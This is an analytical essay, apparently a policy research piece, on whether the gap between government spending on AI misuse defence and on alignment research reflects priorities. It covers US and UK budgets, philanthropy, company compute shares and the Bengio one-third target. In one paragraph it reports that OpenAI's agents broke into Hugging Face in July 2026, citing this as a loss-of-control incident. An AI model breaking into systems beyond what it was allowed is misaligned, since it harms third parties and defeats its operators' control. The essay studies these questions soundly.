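The $0.1 billion is harder to justify. The post cites two figures, the US institute's $10 million and an estimate of $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion for AI safety funding worldwide. Neither measures US government spending, because the first is too narrow and the second too broad. Using the $10 million would make the ratio 80,000, so the author chose a cautious round number between the two. That number is probably about right as an upper limit for identifiable alignment spending. But spending would reach $0.1 billion if just 3.5% of the $2.8 billion in federal AI research were for alignment or safety, and nobody has published a breakdown that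 would show the actual share.

A later letter, *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment*, repeats the ratio but gives AI safety spending as "$0.1 billion", without the "less than", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. The same page puts spending on AI capabilities at roughly 1,000 times alignment funding, based on $200 billion to $600 billion or more against $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion worldwide. Those figures give a ratio of anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000, and most of the money on both sides is private.

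The military figure is already out of date. The Senate's FY2027 defence bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 11,000 times the $0.1 billion figure. The full request of $1.45 trillion would raise the ratio to 14,500, but $350 billion of it depends on Congress passing a separate reconciliation law.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between investment in AI capabilities and investment in safety, which it attributes to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The page also compares more than $100 billion of company spending with about $10 million of "public sector safety research", which gives the same ratio. But the $10 million is the budget of the American AI safety institute alone. The page also lists $100 million for Britain's institute, $50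 million for Canada's and over €100 million for implementing the EU's AI Act.

Using the whole list would cut the ratio to roughly 400, but the list has its own problems. Canada's figure is in Canadian dollars and covers five years. The list also includes enforcement of the AI Act, which is regulation and largely unrelated to loss of control, and it counts each institute's full budget as safety spending, including its work on misuse.

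## Does unequal spending show that governments care less about loss of control?

Unequal spending alone does not show that governments care less about loss of control. The largest American ratios compare budgets that nobody weighed against each other, and most of the misuse money in them predates advanced AI. British ministers' choices since 2023 are better evidence. They divided new money roughly evenly between misuse defence and alignment research until the October 2026 Budget, which seems to favour misuse defence.

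### The case for reading budgets as priorities

A government's spending is better evidence of its priorities than its statements are, because a minister can call both misuse and loss of control urgent, but money for a vaccine laboratory can't also pay for alignment research. The minister also has to win that money from colleagues who want it for hospitals or roads. The Treasury presented the October 2026 package as protection against AI-enabled threats in general, but only £40 million was plainly for loss of control. Biosecurity and cyber defence got £295 million, and UK AISI, which works on both risks, got £120 million.

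A president's budget request states an intention but does not commit anyone to spending the money. An appropriation is therefore better evidence of a government's priorities, and a record of actual spending is better still.

Even so, a ranking of risks doesn't follow directly from a spending ratio. Suppose a government divides one sum between the two risks, and each further 1% of spending on a risk removes about the same amount of it. The best division is then

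M / L = (w_M × e_M) / (w_L × e_L)

where M and L are spending on misuse defence and on loss of control, w is how much the government wants to reduce each risk, and e is how far a 1% rise in spending reduces it. If M is five times L, the government may be five times as worried about misuse. Or it may worry equally about both and believe that misuse money works five times as well. The ratio can't separate these explanations.

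The formula also assumes that somebody divides a single sum. Congress funds vaccines, CAISI and military cybersecurity through three spending bills, each from a different subcommittee. The president and Congress also disagree, as when Congress gave the preparedness agency ASPR 31% more than he had requested. So it is hard to tell whose priorities an American ratio would reflect. A British Budget comes from one chancellor, which makes it a better test.

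### Old budgets and new money

Most spending on biodefence and cybersecurity began long before language models were a concern, so the totals don't show how much governments care about AI misuse. Comparing changes in spending since 2022 avoids this problem for AI-specific programmes, because almost none of them existed then.

Britain's AI institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023, Safeguarded AI from 2024 and the Alignment Project from 2025, so the estimate of British spending in 2025/26 also measures the change since 2022. By that estimate, Britain spent between half and nearly twice as much on misuse as on loss of control, which does not suggest that ministers neglected loss of control. The October 2026 Budget does favour misuse, by about four or five to one once UK AISI's £120 million is divided between the risks, but only if programmes that also deal with natural outbreaks and ordinary hackers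 are counted in full.

The American result depends on which year the comparison ends in. Under the rough division of CAISI's work used earlier, $3.75 million of its $10 million is for misuse and $1.25 million is for loss of control, all of it new since 2022. With AIxCC's yearly cost added, the increase for misuse by FY2025 was 15 to 23 times the increase for loss of control. By FY2026 the ratio was 3, because AIxCC, a competition, had finished on schedule in the autumn of 2025. That fall is poor evidence that the government lost most of its interest in misuse. Both ratios leave out the NSF's safety grants from 2023, because their alignment share is unknown.

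For general programmes, comparing changes in spending doesn't help much. ASPR's 1.6% increase in FY2026 was about $58 million, almost six times CAISI's whole appropriation, though it probably didn't keep up with inflation. The FY2027 request would add $3 billion to military cybersecurity, cut $356 million from ASPR and raise CAISI's funding from the $10 million Congress provided for FY2026 to $28 million. The Pentagon has not clearly tied its increase to AI, and the proposed cut to ASPR doesn't mean the president thinks AI has made biological attacks less likely.

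Timing could also explain some of the new spending. A government that fears loss of control more might still pay first for defences against attacks that are already happening. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious software vulnerabilities in under a month, some of which had gone unnoticed for over twenty years. In May 2026, researchers from thirteen countries put cyber misuse first among the risks they raised with policymakers, ahead of biosecurity.

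This explanation has become weaker, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then brought in two outside organisations to investigate. Governments can no longer treat loss of control as something that happens only in laboratories, although this incident was far from an irreversible loss.

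### Unequal costs

Vaccines need factories, trials and cold storage, whereas alignment research mostly needs people and computing power. A government that cared equally about both could easily spend a hundred times as much on vaccines.

Comparing each budget with a stated need removes some of this difference. The countermeasures figures below come from the health agencies' own estimate for FY2027, and the CAISI figures come from IFP's two cost estimates.

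| | Stated need, per year | FY2026 appropriation | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza | $13.7bn | $2.2bn (16%) | $1.7bn (12%) |
| CAISI, "equipped" | $84m | $10m (12%) | $28m (33%) |
| CAISI, "limited" | $26m | $10m (38%) | $28m (108%) |

The large American spending gap disappears when funding is compared with what each side's supporters wanted. Congress gave both sides a similar share of that amount, and the president treats CAISI better than vaccines in his request.

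The exact percentages are unreliable because both estimates come from people who want the money, and the $13.7 billion is for one expensive year in a five-year plan. CAISI's needs also differ from those of alignment research, which would take only a small part of even the $84 million. But the table shows that a spending ratio in the hundreds can be consistent with governments treating the two problems similarly.

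Research findings are also easier to share than vaccines. A country needs its own stock of vaccines to protect its people, but its engineers can read papers from abroad. The Paris Peace Forum finds that most G7 countries don't fund AI safety and security research themselves and rely on evidence produced elsewhere. Japan's institute tests models but commissions no outside research. These governments may be free-riding, but a government can do that even if it takes the risk seriously.

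### Could researchers use more money?

Applications to the Alignment Project suggest that low spending on alignment research can't be justified by a lack of people to fund. UK AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted applications, and funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. Some of those 41 were presumably weaker, but the Paris Peace Forum cites research in which two reviewers of the same proposal agreed little more often than chance, so the selection may not reliably reflect quality.

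Donors have also quickly found people willing to take large sums. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the research fund it financed had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, though this is not evidence of how good the funded work was.

The shortage of experienced researchers is a better argument for caution. AI companies offer higher pay and better computing than universities, and they decide which outsiders may study their most capable models. If a government doubled its grants, it might mostly be bidding for the same few people. The Paris Peace Forum, writing about research on AI and cyberattacks, thinks the way funders allocate money is a bigger constraint than the amount. One American donor told the Forum that a grant takes about five months from the call for proposals to payment, even in the best case.

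Money can increase the number of researchers, but slowly. Kraprayoon proposes a US fellowship for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and grant managers. It would cost around $40 million a year and could start as a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. Even the pilot could cost as much as CAISI's yearly appropriation. The shortage of people justifies increasing funding in steps, but does not adequately explain keeping it near $10 million for three years.

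### Private funding

If companies and charities already pay for alignment research, a government can reasonably spend its own money elsewhere. Suppose work on each risk needs £100 million a year, and private funders give £60 million for loss of control and nothing for misuse. A government that treats the two risks identically and fills both gaps would spend £100 million on misuse and £40 million on loss of control, a ratio of 2.5.

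Charities pay for a lot of this work. The Paris Peace Forum puts philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research at around $200 million a year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, directed over $50 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to give about $40 million that year through one call for technical research. According to Stan, Coefficient Giving also gave a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. These sums probably overlap, and not all the money is for alignment.

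Companies may spend more than charities, but their figures are poor. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the 6% may be too low. But "safety" presumably includes safeguards against misuse as well as alignment research.

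Nobody outside the company appears to have audited the 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for independent evaluators to check such numbers, but this hasn't happened yet. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus for the company's stock market listing didn't give a sum for safety research.

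A rough sum is still possible. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. If half of that was for research and 6% of the research was on safety, the company spent about $270 million on computing for safety in six months. This applies a single week in July to the half-year before it, and the half is a guess. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading AI company's accounts in which at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving customers, so the true share could be higher. (Gan's own model gives safety 5% of all computing, but that is an assumption and doesn't support Anthropic's figure.)

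Even a quarter of $270 million would be more than Britain and Canada together spend on alignment grants in a year, so private funding is a serious alternative explanation for low public spending. This explanation also fits the history, since governments and industry paid for most cybersecurity research from the start, whereas charities paid for most AI safety research until Britain opened its institute in 2023.

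A worried government still has good reasons not to leave alignment research to others. Kraprayoon argues that companies fix failures that customers notice, but underinvest in costly basic research with no quick return. Companies also choose what to publish about their own models.

Charitable funding could also disappear. When FTX collapsed, its grantees suddenly lost their support. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of today's main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was probably above 10%. Another wondered whether the lost funding would matter, because safety funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled.

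The opposite could also happen. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection is unverified, covers all causes, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

Private money also pays for misuse defence. Banks buy their own cybersecurity, and DNA companies screen their own orders. A comparison that includes private spending on loss of control should also include private spending on misuse defence, and this could make the ratio larger.

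### Rules instead of money

A government can require companies to reduce either risk and spend very little itself. DNA screening is the main example for misuse.

To address loss of control, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers should have to prove their systems are safe enough, and that governments should be ready to license or halt the most dangerous projects. A law like that could do more about loss of control than any grant scheme, but because developers would pay for the proof, the government's budget would show only the salaries of the officials who enforce it.

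Those salaries do matter, because a strict law is little better evidence of concern than a speech if the government hires nobody who can check a company's claims. Bengio and colleagues warned that national institutions needed far more money and talent than almost any plan at the time would give them.

Recent American measures focus more on misuse than on loss of control. Besides the National Security Agency's cyber tests, the June 2026 executive order led to Gold Eagle, a body that coordinates software repairs across critical infrastructure, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The EU's code of practice for AI companies covers both risks. These choices are better evidence of governments' priorities than vaccine budgets, because officials made them with advanced AI in mind.

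### Money that reduces both risks

An AI system that escaped its operators could use the same software flaws as a criminal, so fixing those flaws helps against both. Bengio and colleagues point out that alignment research also helps against misuse. Defenders will eventually need powerful AI systems to stop AI-enabled attacks, and they can't rely on those systems without that research.

Suppose a share s of misuse spending also reduces loss of control. Counting that share on both sides changes the ratio R to

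R / (1 + sR)

If s is 10%, a ratio of 5 falls to 3.3. Large ratios fall much more. If s is only 1%, the highest American ratio falls from 630 to 86, and no ratio can exceed 100.

Nobody has measured what share of spending on misuse defences also helps against loss of control. The share is probably well above 1% for software repairs and much lower for vaccines, which would help only if an AI system used a biological weapon. Vaccines don't reveal whether a model is deceiving its operators. This overlap is a good reason to distrust the largest ratios of misuse to alignment spending, but a government that funded only misuse defences would still leave the main alignment problems unsolved.

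### The one-third recommendation

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would be a useful standard for judging whether a government spends enough, but it covers more than alignment. Their list of research needs includes reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled biological and cyber threats, so a government could in principle meet the target with very little alignment research.

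For the United States, a third of the $2.8 billion requested for AI research in FY2026 would be about $930 million. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies move only 5% to 10% of existing AI research funds to security and assurance, which would be $140 million to $280 million.

It is unclear whether any government has adopted the recommendation. The American report on computing research gives no total for AI safety, and the British research plan gives no overall AI figure for its largest funder, so neither document shows whether its country meets the standard. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of the recommended share, though it is a share of computing rather than of a research budget.
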